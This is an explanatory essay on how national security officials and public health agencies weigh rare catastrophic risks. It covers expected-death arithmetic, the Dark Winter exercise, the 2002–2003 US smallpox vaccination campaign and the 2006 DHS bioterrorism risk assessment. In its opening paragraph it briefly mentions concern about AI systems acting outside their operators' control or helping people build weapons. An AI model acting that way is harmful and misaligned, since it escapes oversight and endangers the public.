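# How national security officials treat catastrophic risk from biotechnology and AI

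## How public health and national security each judge rare disasters

National security officials plan for events that are improbable but could kill millions of people or, at the extreme, end civilisation. In the late 1990s US officials began preparing for a biological attack, with smallpox and anthrax among their main concerns. They later began to worry about engineered pandemics and about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that might act outside their operators' control or help people build weapons. Public health agencies deal with some of the same dangers, especially pandemics, but they usually start with the diseases that are already killing people and ask where additional money would save the most lives, so the two professions can disagree about whether to spend anything on the same virus.

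The two fields differ in emphasis. Health agencies also stockpile drugs and rehearse for outbreaks that may never come, and intelligence agencies also employ statisticians. But when an event has never happened, the judgment of its risk depends heavily on where the analysis starts.

### Disease burden and cost-effectiveness

Public health priorities are based on surveillance, the routine collection of data on who falls ill, who dies and of what. Much of this data comes from death registers, disease registries and household surveys. The Global Burden of Disease study is the largest attempt to combine such data. Bhutta (2025), in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, traces the study back to 1991; its first results covered 106 conditions across eight world regions. The main paper of the latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, covers 204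 countries and territories. *Changing Epidemiology of Refractive Disorders in the Western Pacific Region, 1990–2023*, a paper on eyesight that uses the same data, reports that the edition draws on more than 310,000 sources.

The study's unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. A death 40 years earlier than expected counts as 40 DALYs, and ten years lived with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health count as 2. A disease's burden is the total number of DALYs (or deaths) it causes in a population over a given period. Measured in DALYs, a disease that kills children has a greater burden than one that kills the same number of people in their eighties.

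Burden shows where the harm is, and cost-effectiveness analysis compares what different remedies achieve for the money. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to buy. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count healthy years gained rather than lost. Since April 2026 its committees have applied a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, replacing the earlier range of £20,000 to £30,000. A drug that costs £60,000 and gives a patient three more years in full health costs £20,000 per QALY, which is good value by this standard. If the three years are at half of full health, the drug yields 1.5 QALYs at £40,000 each, which would normally be too expensive.

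NICE relaxes its rule for ultra-rare diseases, going as high as £300,000 per QALY, partly because researchers struggle to gather evidence on so few patients. Even these diseases have some patients, whereas smallpox has infected nobody since 1978. Its measured burden is therefore zero, and would still be zero just before an attack.

### How security analysts judge a threat

Security analysts start with people who might want to do harm. They ask what an adversary is able to do (capability) and what it wants to do (intent). Speaking to Stanford Engineering about cyberattacks, the political scientist Amy Zegart asked these two questions and looked for answers in the Director of National Intelligence's annual threat assessment to Congress. Neither capability nor intent measures how often attacks happen. Intent can also change faster than capability, since a state may spend ten years building a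 weapon and then change its mind within a week about using it.

An intelligent adversary watches the defences and changes plans in response, whereas influenza viruses mutate without anyone steering them towards the gaps in a vaccination programme. Officials at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tried to account for this when choosing projects. Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), an interview with the agency's former director Jason Matheny, lists the questions his staff added to the usual ones. They asked how long a rival state would need to weaponise the technology after learning of it, how long a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s would need, whether the United States would regret the invention if somebody stole it, and whether defences could be developed first.

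Planners write scenarios when they have no record of past events to work from. In *Preparedness Indicators*, the sociologist Lakoff (2022) traces this practice to the US Office of Defense Mobilization, which in the 1950s had to plan for a nuclear war it could not picture from past experience. Its classified Mobilization Plan D-Minus of 1957 set out where the bombs would fall, how many civilians would die and which factories would be lost. Dozens of pages of tables listed what each agency should do about food, fuel, housing and so on, and exercises tested whether the agencies could do it. Planners using this method do not need to estimate the probability of an attack, because they assume it happens and look for what would fail.

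In Schneider's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny recalls asking the strategist Andrew Marshall which of the methods invented at RAND, a research organisation that grew out of Air Force planning after the Second World War, had mattered most. Marshall chose war games over deterrence theory and game theory because they made decision makers notice that their assumptions were unrealistic. Many of these games are highly classified, which makes outside scrutiny difficult. Any epidemiologist with the data can challenge an estimate of deaths from measles, but outsiders cannot check a claim about a foreign weapons programme when the evidence is secret. Matheny also told Statecraft that officials overestimate how well they keep secrets, and he thought it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance that a classified technology would be stolen.

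Deterrence makes the record even harder to interpret. A government deters an attack by convincing the enemy that the losses from retaliation would outweigh any gains from the attack. If no attack happens, the policy may have worked, or nobody may have been planning one.

Officials often defend spending on such dangers as insurance. A family pays more in premiums than it can expect to lose in a fire because losing the house would ruin it, and nobody calls the premium wasted in a year without a fire. A country cannot easily recover from some losses either. But insurers set premiums by knowing roughly how often houses burn, and nobody has a comparable figure for engineered pandemics. The analogy therefore supports spending something but doesn't show how much.

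### Expected deaths

Much depends on that missing figure. Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people every year, and a rare event, such as an engineered pandemic, would kill 100 million. The expected deaths from the event are 100 million multiplied by its probability.

| Chance of the event each year | Expected deaths each year | Compared with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Twice as many |
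| 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 | The same |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | A fifth as many |

If dangers are ranked by expected deaths, the rare event deserves priority over the disease when its probability is 1 in 1,000, but not when it is 1 in 10,000.

The historical record cannot settle which figure is right. A century without the event has a probability of about 90 percent if the true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year (0.999 to the power of 100), and about 99 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should therefore put 52 percent on the lower one after such a century, barely more than the 50 percent they started with. Favouring the lower figure by 20 to 1 would take roughly 3,300 years without the event, and the chance would have to stay constant throughout. It will not if the danger comes from laboratory techniques that are a few decades old and getting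 cheaper. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot give or agree on reliable probabilities.

Averaging the two figures does not help much. A planner who gives each half the weight expects 55,000 deaths a year, slightly more than from the disease. But 50,000 of those come from the higher figure, so the disagreement is still about how much weight to give the pessimists' estimate.

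The two risks can also be compared by the cost of saving a life. If $1 billion a year would cut deaths from the disease by a tenth, it would save 5,000 lives a year at $200,000 each. If the same sum would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth, it would save an expected 10,000 lives a year at the higher probability, or $100,000 each, but only 1,000 at the lower one, or $1 million each. Epidemiologists could check within a few years whether deaths from the disease had fallen, but nobody could observe the risk of the catastrophe falling from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,111.

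Worst-case planning sets probability aside, which is reasonable when the precaution is cheap. It gives little guidance on choosing between two expensive precautions, because almost any scenario looks urgent if the imagined harm is large enough. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018) describes how Bill Gates drew on a simulation of pandemic influenza to warn that over 30 million people would die in six months, and pledged $12 million towards a universal flu vaccine. The 30 million is an estimate of deaths if such a pandemic occurs, based on assumptions about infection rate and lethality, and does not include how likely the pandemic is. The vaccine may well have been worth funding, but the simulation alone could not show that.

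### Public health prepares for rare outbreaks too

Gates's campaign is part of a wider change in public health. Lakoff (2008), in *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, argued that over three decades US health officials, like their counterparts in national security, had come to see infectious disease as something to prepare for as well as prevent. His later article gives three examples. In 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on cross-border outbreaks, so that authorities could detect a new disease early and respond together. The same year the White House published a strategy for pandemic influenza. The US government had also created a national stockpile of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests for biological and similar threats), and after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 it added antiviral drugs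 and equipment for respiratory disease.

Preparedness needs its own measures, which are harder to test than a death count. In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published an index that ranked 195 countries by their readiness for an epidemic. It scored capacities such as laboratory work and reporting, whereas an ordinary development index would use life expectancy or infant mortality. The United States ranked first, but a year later its death toll from COVID-19 was among the highest in the world. Lakoff thinks the useful question is what the index was built to measure. That seems fair, because a country can have excellent laboratories and still respond badly. But officials may not find out how useful a readiness score is until a disaster happens.

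Lakoff also separates two aims that are easily confused because both are called "security." Population security means improving people's health and living conditions over the long run, while vital systems security means keeping the economy and the government working through a crisis. A country can pursue both, but *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* reports a worry that emergency preparation draws money away from present needs. It also describes the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when the WHO's emergency declaration triggered vaccine contracts that wealthy countries had signed in advance. Those countries bought nearly everything the manufacturers could produce, and donations to poorer countries fell well short of need.

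### Existential risk, existential threats and securitisation

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became US law in December 2022, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Some philosophers define existential risk more broadly than the Act, to include a permanent collapse of civilisation.

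These definitions set no minimum probability or number of deaths. The imaginary event above would kill a little over 1 percent of the world's population, so it is far from an existential risk, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it would set back civilisation. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, applied the wording to the government's first assessment under the Act and concluded that climate change, though serious, is not an existential risk. Confusingly, the Act also has the term "global catastrophic and existential threats", for which the destruction of critical infrastructure is enough, even without extinction.

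In security studies, an "existential threat" is usually a threat to the survival of a state. A neighbour that could conquer a small country and abolish its government is an existential threat to that country, even if nearly all its citizens would survive. An official who calls a rival power or a pathogen an existential threat may therefore not mean that it could cause human extinction, and a reader who assumes the statutory meaning will think the official is making a much larger claim.

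The phrase can also make exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, seem justified. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars developed the idea of securitisation in the 1990s to describe how people do this by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. The concept is about what changes once an audience accepts that description, whether or not the danger is real.

According to *The Securitization of American Public Health*, the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed in 2001 gave officials an opening to present public health as a matter of national security. Money came in, and local health departments turned towards bioterrorism and emergency planning, while important parts of their ordinary capacity remained underfunded.

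Experts disagree about whether the bargain paid off. Think Global Health, discussing an essay by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, takes COVID-19 as proof that decades of calling pandemics a security priority had produced mostly rhetoric. It points out that for years the United States put its HIV/AIDS programme in Africa ahead of pandemic preparedness, which is hard to explain if officials believed their own warnings about direct threats to the country. Security arguments did help to raise money for the HIV programme, but so did the humanitarian case, and HIV was already causing deaths that could be counted. The failure in 2020 is weaker evidence against the security argument than it looks, because nobody knows how much less the United States would have spent on pandemics if officials had never made that argument.

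### Jason Matheny's career

Matheny, the former IARPA director, came to security from public health. He had wanted to be an architect, but as a student in Chicago he read in a World Bank report that about 2.5 million people a year, mostly children, were dying of vaccine-preventable diseases, and the number helped change his mind (RAND, *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'*, 2022). He took a master's degree in public health and a doctorate in economics (Eaves 2017). He also published in the reference work *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (Computer History Museum, *Jason Matheny*), which compares health programmes by what they achieve for their cost.

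Matheny was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had synthesised poliovirus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades helping to eradicate smallpox, and he now thought it was only a matter of time before someone could rebuild that virus. The news would not have changed any table of disease burden. Matheny read what he could about biotechnology and risk, kept coming across Andrew Marshall's name, and emailed him. Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, invited him to Washington.

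*IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 and worked at first on detecting biological weapons. The agency also funded some work that a health department might have done. The Computer History Museum mentions teams at Harvard that detected the West African Ebola outbreak from early signs of disease. The signals used in such work included cancelled dinner reservations and crowded pharmacies.

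He also backed research into forecasting. IARPA held tournaments in which thousands of people predicted world events and were scored on their accuracy. Matheny told Statecraft that a person's estimate is the truth plus some random error and some systematic bias. Averaging many estimates tends to cancel the random error, and it tends to cancel the bias too if the forecasters have different information and think in different ways. The best results came from averaging the forecasts of people who were consistently accurate. This is a real advance on discussion among a few senior officials, but it does not solve the hardest cases, because a forecaster who gives a catastrophe 1 chance in 1,000 a year and one who gives it 1 in 10,000 will get almost the same score in nearly every year.

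After directing IARPA, Matheny founded a centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University and worked in the White House. He became head of RAND in 2022 and still held the post in October 2026 (RAND, 2026). His worries have been fairly steady. Eaves (2017) listed biotechnology, cybertechnology and AI as the technologies that concerned Matheny most. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that he was kept up at night by the use of AI to develop cyber and biological weapons against which there were no reliable defences.

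His argument about viruses shows his training in both fields. He told RAND in 2022 that anyone could synthesise a new virus for $100,000, while developing a vaccine costs more than $1 billion, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Health economists also compare costs, but his comparison is about what an attacker could do. It does not show how many people have the skill and the wish to start a pandemic, and making a virus is much easier than making one that spreads.

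In the same interview, Matheny said he hoped people would remember him for reducing the risk of human extinction by ".00000001 percent or greater". That is one chance in ten billion, or less than one expected death averted among the roughly eight billion people alive, which would be a small achievement for a career by the standards of disease control. The expected benefit is much larger for someone who also counts the people who would never be born. Matheny's interest in extinction goes back to at least 2007, when he wrote a paper on how to reduce the risk, according to The Cipher Brief's *Meet The 'Apocaloptimist' of National Security Dr. Jason Matheny*.

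## The US smallpox vaccination campaign of 2002 and 2003

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, until a worldwide vaccination programme wiped it out. By 2001 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially held the virus. American children had not routinely received the vaccine since 1972, so most people under 30 had no protection. In December 2002 the US government announced it would start vaccinating again, beginning with soldiers and hospital staff.

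Health agencies do not normally vaccinate against a disease that has no cases, and the smallpox vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time. The government vaccinated people anyway because somebody hostile might have kept the virus.

### The Dark Winter exercise

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, for Dark Winter, an exercise in which they played a National Security Council facing a smallpox attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies had designed it with three partner organisations. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played the director, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

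In the scenario, terrorists released the virus in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta and infected 3,000 people before anyone noticed. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. Three weeks after the release, 16,000 people in 25 states had fallen ill, 1,000 of them had died, and the vaccine had run out. The players argued over who had the authority to do what. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* records Keating's warning that governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies".

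The projected toll depended mostly on how many people each patient was assumed to infect. The designers assumed ten (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby 2002, *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*). At that rate, 3,000 first cases lead to 30,000 in the second generation, 300,000 in the third and 3 million in the fourth, and a million of those 3 million people die. This was the worst case, in which vaccination and isolation fail to slow the disease. Other modellers at the time assumed about three new infections per patient, because most past outbreaks had spread more slowly. At that rate, the fourth generation has 81,000 cases instead of 3 million.

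Critics thought a transmission rate of ten was far too high. Smallpox patients are usually bedridden with fever before they become very infectious, so they mainly infect relatives and hospital staff. O'Toole and colleagues replied that a lower rate would be irresponsibly optimistic, because few Americans were still immune and doctors who had never seen the disease would be slow to recognise it. They drew partly on an outbreak in Yugoslavia in 1972, when doctors missed the first cases and 175 people caught the disease. But the anthropologist Ronald Barrett pointed out that this epidemic fell mainly on marginalised Kosovan Albanians, who already had little public health provision. The outbreak also ended within about two months, once the authorities recognised it and started vaccinating, so ten is a better guide to the first weeks of an undetected attack than to the fourth generation of cases.

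Dark Winter tested how officials would cope with an attack and did not estimate how likely one was. It mattered more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of the exercise within days and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine.

### From 20,000 people to ten million

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In June 2001, the same month as the Dark Winter exercise, the committee concluded that the risk of exposure to smallpox was low and that the benefits of vaccinating people in advance did not outweigh the complications. It said it might reconsider if a deliberate release became more likely. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, the CDC asked it to do so.

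In June 2002, the opening remarks at a workshop of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, described the smallpox threat as not appreciably different from a year earlier. A few days later, the government's advisory committee on vaccines voted unanimously against vaccinating the public, according to Lewis's *No mass smallpox vaccination in US*. It wanted to offer the vaccine only to those who would investigate or treat the first cases, whom California Healthline's *Advisory Panel Recommends Limited Provision of Smallpox Vaccine to Health Workers* put at an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people. If an attack came, health workers would isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. This plan had a chance of working because the vaccine can still protect someone who receives it within about three days of exposure.

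The committee's chairman, John Modlin, said officials had told its members the risk was "low but not zero". The members could not put a number on it, so they weighed a risk they assumed to be low against the known risk of the vaccine.

The figure then grew quickly. On 7 July the New York Times reported that the government planned to vaccinate half a million health and emergency workers. In October the committee raised its recommendation to 500,000. Its members had originally expected a few designated hospitals to take all the smallpox patients, but hospitals did not want the designation, and sick people would go to the nearest emergency department anyway. Vaccinating 100 staff at each of about 5,100 hospitals would mean roughly half a million people.

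The reasoning is sensible, but newspapers had reported the government's number three months before the committee arrived at it. Paul Offit, the only member who dissented, said there was a sense that "the course was already set". The Institute of Medicine's *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*, a chapter of its 2005 review of the campaign, records both the committee's explanation and outsiders' suspicion that someone had pressured the committee.

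Senior officials disagreed about whether to vaccinate the general public. Donald Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication campaign and now advised the health department, opposed widespread vaccination because of the side effects. Cheney reportedly wanted it because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate enough people quickly after an attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* similarly argued for voluntary vaccination, because even a local attack might kill a million or more Americans. The vaccine committee remained firmly against offering the vaccine to the public.

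President George W. Bush announced the policy on 13 December 2002. Vaccination would be compulsory for selected soldiers and voluntary for civilians, in three phases. The first phase, the only one that matched the committee's advice, would cover about 500,000 members of health response teams within 30 days. The second would cover up to ten million other health workers, police officers and firefighters. In the third, in 2004, members of the public who insisted could have a newer vaccine that was not yet licensed, although the government recommended against it.

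### Iraq and the one percent rule

Bush said that hostile regimes might possess the virus, but that the government had no information that a release was imminent. In October 2002 the CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, had explained more fully to USA Today why the plan had grown. She said there was still no imminent threat, but the country was considering war and "the context has changed a bit". An enemy that had held back smallpox might use it if the United States invaded, so the risk could depend on American policy as well as on who had the virus.

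Press reports that autumn named Iraq, North Korea, Russia and France as possible holders of undeclared smallpox stocks. The government did not release the intelligence behind its decision, and it never formally tied the vaccinations to the war. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee judged the evidence of smallpox in Iraq weak, and the US inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no smallpox. The precaution may still have been reasonable in 2002. But officials could have told health workers how uncertain the evidence was, and the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* criticised them mainly for not doing so.

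Cheney is also the source of a well-known rule about such evidence. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that in November 2001 Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping Al Qaeda acquire a nuclear weapon. Cheney answered that the government had to treat a one percent chance of this as a certainty in deciding how to respond.

Suskind's story is about nuclear weapons. The rule fits Cheney's reported position on smallpox, but nobody has shown that it determined the government's decision. The Institute of Medicine found little information about how the highest officials reached that decision. It is easier to establish what the rule would have implied for smallpox, because a group of researchers had worked out the harms and benefits of vaccination.

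### When vaccination saves more lives than it costs

*A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette et al., 2003) appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine with support from RAND. It used data from outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War to estimate how smallpox spreads, simulated several kinds of attack, and counted deaths from both smallpox and the vaccine. With no vaccination campaign before the attack, and health workers isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts afterward, the expected deaths were as follows:

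| Attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Virus released from a laboratory | 7 |
| Infected people spreading it deliberately | 19 |
| Attack on a building | 300 |
| Airport attack, low impact | 2,735 |
| Airport attack, high impact | 54,728 |

Vaccinating health workers in advance would cause 25 deaths nationwide, whether or not an attack followed. It would save lives in a large attack, because health workers would be among the most exposed. The break-even probability is the number of deaths the vaccine would cause divided by the number of lives it would save in such an attack. If an attack is more likely than that, vaccination is expected to prevent more deaths than it causes.

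For an attack on a building, Bozzette and colleagues put the break-even probability for vaccinating health workers in advance at 0.22. Dividing the 25 deaths expected from the vaccine by 0.22 implies that advance vaccination would save about 114 lives in such an attack. For the worst airport attack, the break-even probability was 0.002, or 1 in 500, which implies about 12,500 lives saved. The probability to compare with these figures is the chance of an attack at any time while the vaccine still protects people, which is higher than the chance in any one year.

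Vaccinating the public as well would cause 482 deaths, 457 more than vaccinating health workers alone. According to the paper, the chance of an attack would have to be much higher to justify this. In the worst airport attack, about 42,000 people would still die after health workers had been vaccinated. If vaccinating everyone else prevented all those deaths, the expected lives saved would equal the extra vaccine deaths at an attack probability of 457 divided by 42,000, or a little over 1 percent. The real threshold is higher because no campaign reaches everyone. It is higher still for smaller attacks, and in the three smallest scenarios in the table the vaccine would kill more people than the attack.

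If the chance of the worst airport attack is exactly 1 percent, vaccinating health workers saves an expected 125 lives and causes 25 deaths, so expected-value reasoning supports it. Extending vaccination to the public saves at most about 420 more lives but causes 457 deaths, so the same reasoning opposes it. Someone who follows Cheney's rule treats the 1 percent as a certainty, compares 457 deaths with as many as 42,000, and vaccinates everybody. The rule therefore changes the decision for the public but not for health workers. It multiplies the expected benefit by a hundred and leaves the vaccine deaths, which were already close to certain, unchanged.

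*Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a CDC analysis, compares the risks for an individual. Even with a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that produced 1,000 initial cases, an ordinary American would face more risk of serious harm from the vaccine than from smallpox. Those odds imply an expected 100 initial cases in a population of 280 million, or one person in 2.8 million, although the disease would then spread. Health workers had more reason to accept the vaccine because they were more likely to encounter a smallpox patient.

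These models support the committee's instinct to vaccinate responders but not the public. They do not show that vaccinating health workers was right, because nobody could say whether the chance of a very large attack was above or below 1 in 500. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004), in *Rethinking Smallpox*, argued that policymakers had underrated what a competent attacker could do with an aerosol or an engineered virus. That would raise the number of lives at stake, though an engineered strain might also evade the vaccine. The calculation also assumes that the attacker would use smallpox, but an adversary who saw American hospitals vaccinating their staff could switch to anthrax.

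This kind of break-even analysis counts only deaths, but public health agencies would also consider cost. One estimate put the cost of the campaign's second phase at $600 million to $1 billion. If the programme for health workers had cost that much, at a 1 percent chance of the worst attack it would have saved a net 100 expected lives at $6 million to $10 million each, far more than many ordinary health programmes spend per life saved.

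### How the campaign stalled

Civilian vaccinations began on 24 January 2003. State plans called for offering the vaccine to 439,584 people, and in surveys a few months earlier, 61 to 73 percent of the emergency and hospital staff who responded had said they were willing to have it. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had been vaccinated, about 8 percent of the 500,000 that officials had wanted to vaccinate in the first month. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) reports that, after a slow start, between 3,000 and 5,000 people were vaccinated each week, but that this fell to a few hundred a week by the end of April 2003 and to five people in the whole of August 2004.

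The steepest fall in vaccinations followed reports of heart problems. In late March 2003, two civilians and a member of the armed forces died of heart attacks within about three weeks of vaccination. All three had heart disease or risk factors such as smoking, and later analysis found no more heart attacks than expected among similar people. A CDC review counted ten heart attacks and related events among 37,901 civilians within 28 days of vaccination.

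Inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining was more worrying, because the vaccine probably did cause it. Doctors reported 21 suspected or probable civilian cases in 2003, about one for every 1,800 people vaccinated. The older American safety data came mainly from children, in whom doctors could easily have missed the condition. Screening seems to have worked well against the expected complications, and several of the most feared did not occur. But the analysts who had weighed the vaccine's risks in advance had not allowed for heart inflammation, the risk that did most to stop the campaign. In June 2003 the vaccine committee called it unwise to vaccinate anyone beyond the response teams (ACIP 2003).

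Volunteers had other reasons to hesitate. Congress did not pass a law to compensate people injured by the vaccine until April, three months after the first injections. Hospitals worried that staff might pass the vaccine virus to patients with weak immune systems. Major combat in Iraq soon ended, no smallpox had appeared, and officials never updated their assessment of the threat.

The Institute of Medicine put most of the blame on the lack of explanation. Its committee found that the government had never told health workers why it had chosen smallpox, why it wanted to vaccinate 500,000 people and then ten million, or why the matter was urgent if no attack was imminent. The CDC usually explained its scientific reasoning in public, but this time it seemed to be constrained from above. One hospital executive told the committee he suspected that the government knew of a weapon it was not disclosing.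 Others concluded that there was no good evidence. The government had to persuade nurses to take the vaccine because it could not order them to do so on the strength of secret intelligence, as it can with soldiers.

In its review, the committee did not judge whether the policy was right, because that was outside its remit. It also could not say whether the country was better prepared. CDC officials had suggested that as few as 50,000 vaccinated workers could mount an effective response, but they gave no evidence for the figure, and nobody had defined what preparedness for smallpox meant. The committee asked the CDC to define preparedness and then measure it.

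### Whether biodefence money helps or harms public health

Some public health doctors had objected to the whole approach from the start. In *Bioterrorism Preparedness* (2002), Sidel, Gould and Cohen warned that it could weaken the prevention of more significant threats. In *Terrorism "Preparedness"* (2004), Sidel and Levy objected to the scale of the spending and to the diversion of money from urgent health needs. Cohen, Gould and Sidel made the harshest charge in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* (2004), writing that the programmes had contributed to "death, illness, and waste of public health resources without evidence of benefit".

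There is good evidence that the vaccination campaign displaced other work. In March 2003 the national association of county and city health officials surveyed local agencies, and 79 percent said that work on smallpox had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism, even though the campaign was meant to improve preparedness. Health departments also told researchers and reporters of delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics and cuts to tobacco control. One county was trying to contain a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time. The Institute of Medicine collected these accounts, but they do not show how many people fell ill as a result. State budget cuts were also damaging services in the same months.

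One problem was that the federal government had badly underestimated the cost. The CDC expected to spend $10 to $15 per person. Associations of state and local health officials, counting training, screening and staff time, calculated averages of $265 and $204. By the time the federal government provided an extra $100 million in May 2003, one local agency had already cut other commitments.

The later finding on heart attacks weakened Cohen and colleagues' claim that several deaths had resulted from the vaccinations. Their point about the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, was more troubling. Investigators had linked the spores to US military laboratories, so biodefence research may have supplied the anthrax used in the attack that did most to justify expanding biodefence.

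Defenders of the spending point to its lasting benefits. The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $305 million in 2001 to $2.98 billion in 2002, and most of it went to purposes other than vaccinating nurses. Some funded state laboratories, disease surveillance and the national stockpile of medical countermeasures. The CDC's Laboratory Response Network, which the agency founded in 1999 to prepare for bioterrorism, enabled states to test for dangerous pathogens whatever their origin. A natural outbreak tested these preparations in May and June 2003, when monkeypox (now called mpox), a milder relative of smallpox, spread in the Midwest. Familiarity with smallpox helped, although no one alerted the CDC for 13 days.

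The best example came almost two decades later, in 2022, when mpox spread around the world, mainly among men who have sex with men, and infected about 30,000 people in the United States. Laboratories in the network already had a test. The government also had a claim on a vaccine, JYNNEOS, which it had paid a Danish company to develop against smallpox. JYNNEOS was meant for people with eczema or weakened immune systems, for whom the older vaccine was unsafe. The Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy* had reported that about 28 million Americans had eczema and 10 million had weakened immune systems. JYNNEOS also suited the mpox outbreak, because many of those at risk had HIV, and Americans received more than a million doses. Estimates of its protection against mpox after two doses range from 66 to 89 percent.

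A health agency would probably not have paid for that vaccine on the basis of American mpox cases before 2022, since there were hardly any. The example has limits, though. The government had let millions of doses expire, and when the outbreak began it had only about 2,400 ready to use in the United States, with most of the rest still in Denmark. It also held more than 100 million doses of ACAM2000, a descendant of the vaccine used in 2003, but doctors rarely used it because of its side effects. Tecovirimat, an antiviral stockpiled against smallpox, did not speed recovery from mpox in later trials. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mpox had been killing children for decades, received its first large deliveries of vaccine only in September 2024.

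The two sides are to some extent judging different spending. The critics' best evidence concerns a rushed campaign against a single disease, while the defenders' concerns laboratories and a safer vaccine that could be used against several. In 2003 the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Smallpox Vaccination Program* repeated a warning that some of the new money was moving from general infrastructure to "single-agent preparedness". Defenders can fairly reply that the general money may have depended on the fear of a particular attack. As that fear faded between 2002 and 2004, the CDC's bioterrorism grants to state and local health agencies fell from $918 million to $849 million.

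## The 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment and the National Research Council's objections

The experts who advised on smallpox vaccination had no estimate of how likely an attack was. In April 2004 President Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, which required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. Officials were to use the results to decide what to spend on research, planning and preparedness.

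DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and finished its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), these were 27 natural pathogens and one engineered form of anthrax that resists several drugs.

DHS also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. The council's committee harshly criticized it in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), and DHS published a long rebuttal.

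### An attack in 17 steps

The method came from nuclear engineering. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability from past cases, so they break an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimate the probability of each. Battelle's analysts did the same for a biological attack, using an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step into the possible outcomes. They then estimated the number of deaths for each path through the tree.

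The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review, lists 17 steps in the assessment. The analysts began with how often four kinds of attacker, from state-sponsored organisations to lone individuals, might attempt an attack. The next steps covered the attacker's choice of one of eight kinds of target and one of the 28 agents. Later steps covered how the attacker acquired, produced and transported the agent, how likely the authorities were to stop the attack, and whether anyone noticed it.

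The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities along it. If an attacker has a 0.2 chance of choosing a certain agent, a 0.5 chance of obtaining it and a 0.3 chance of avoiding arrest, the route has a probability of 0.03. If 10,000 people would die at the end of that route, it adds 300 expected deaths. The real routes had far more branches. A typical one had a probability of about one in ten billion and ended in tens of thousands of deaths or more. The tree for anthrax alone had over 35 million routes, of which about 870,000 ended in an attack with a nonzero probability.

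DHS used separate models to estimate how an agent would spread through air, food or water, how many people would fall ill and how well treatment would work. It added up the results for all of an agent's routes to get that agent's risk. DHS also estimated illnesses and direct economic losses, but based the main ranking on deaths.

### Where the probabilities came from

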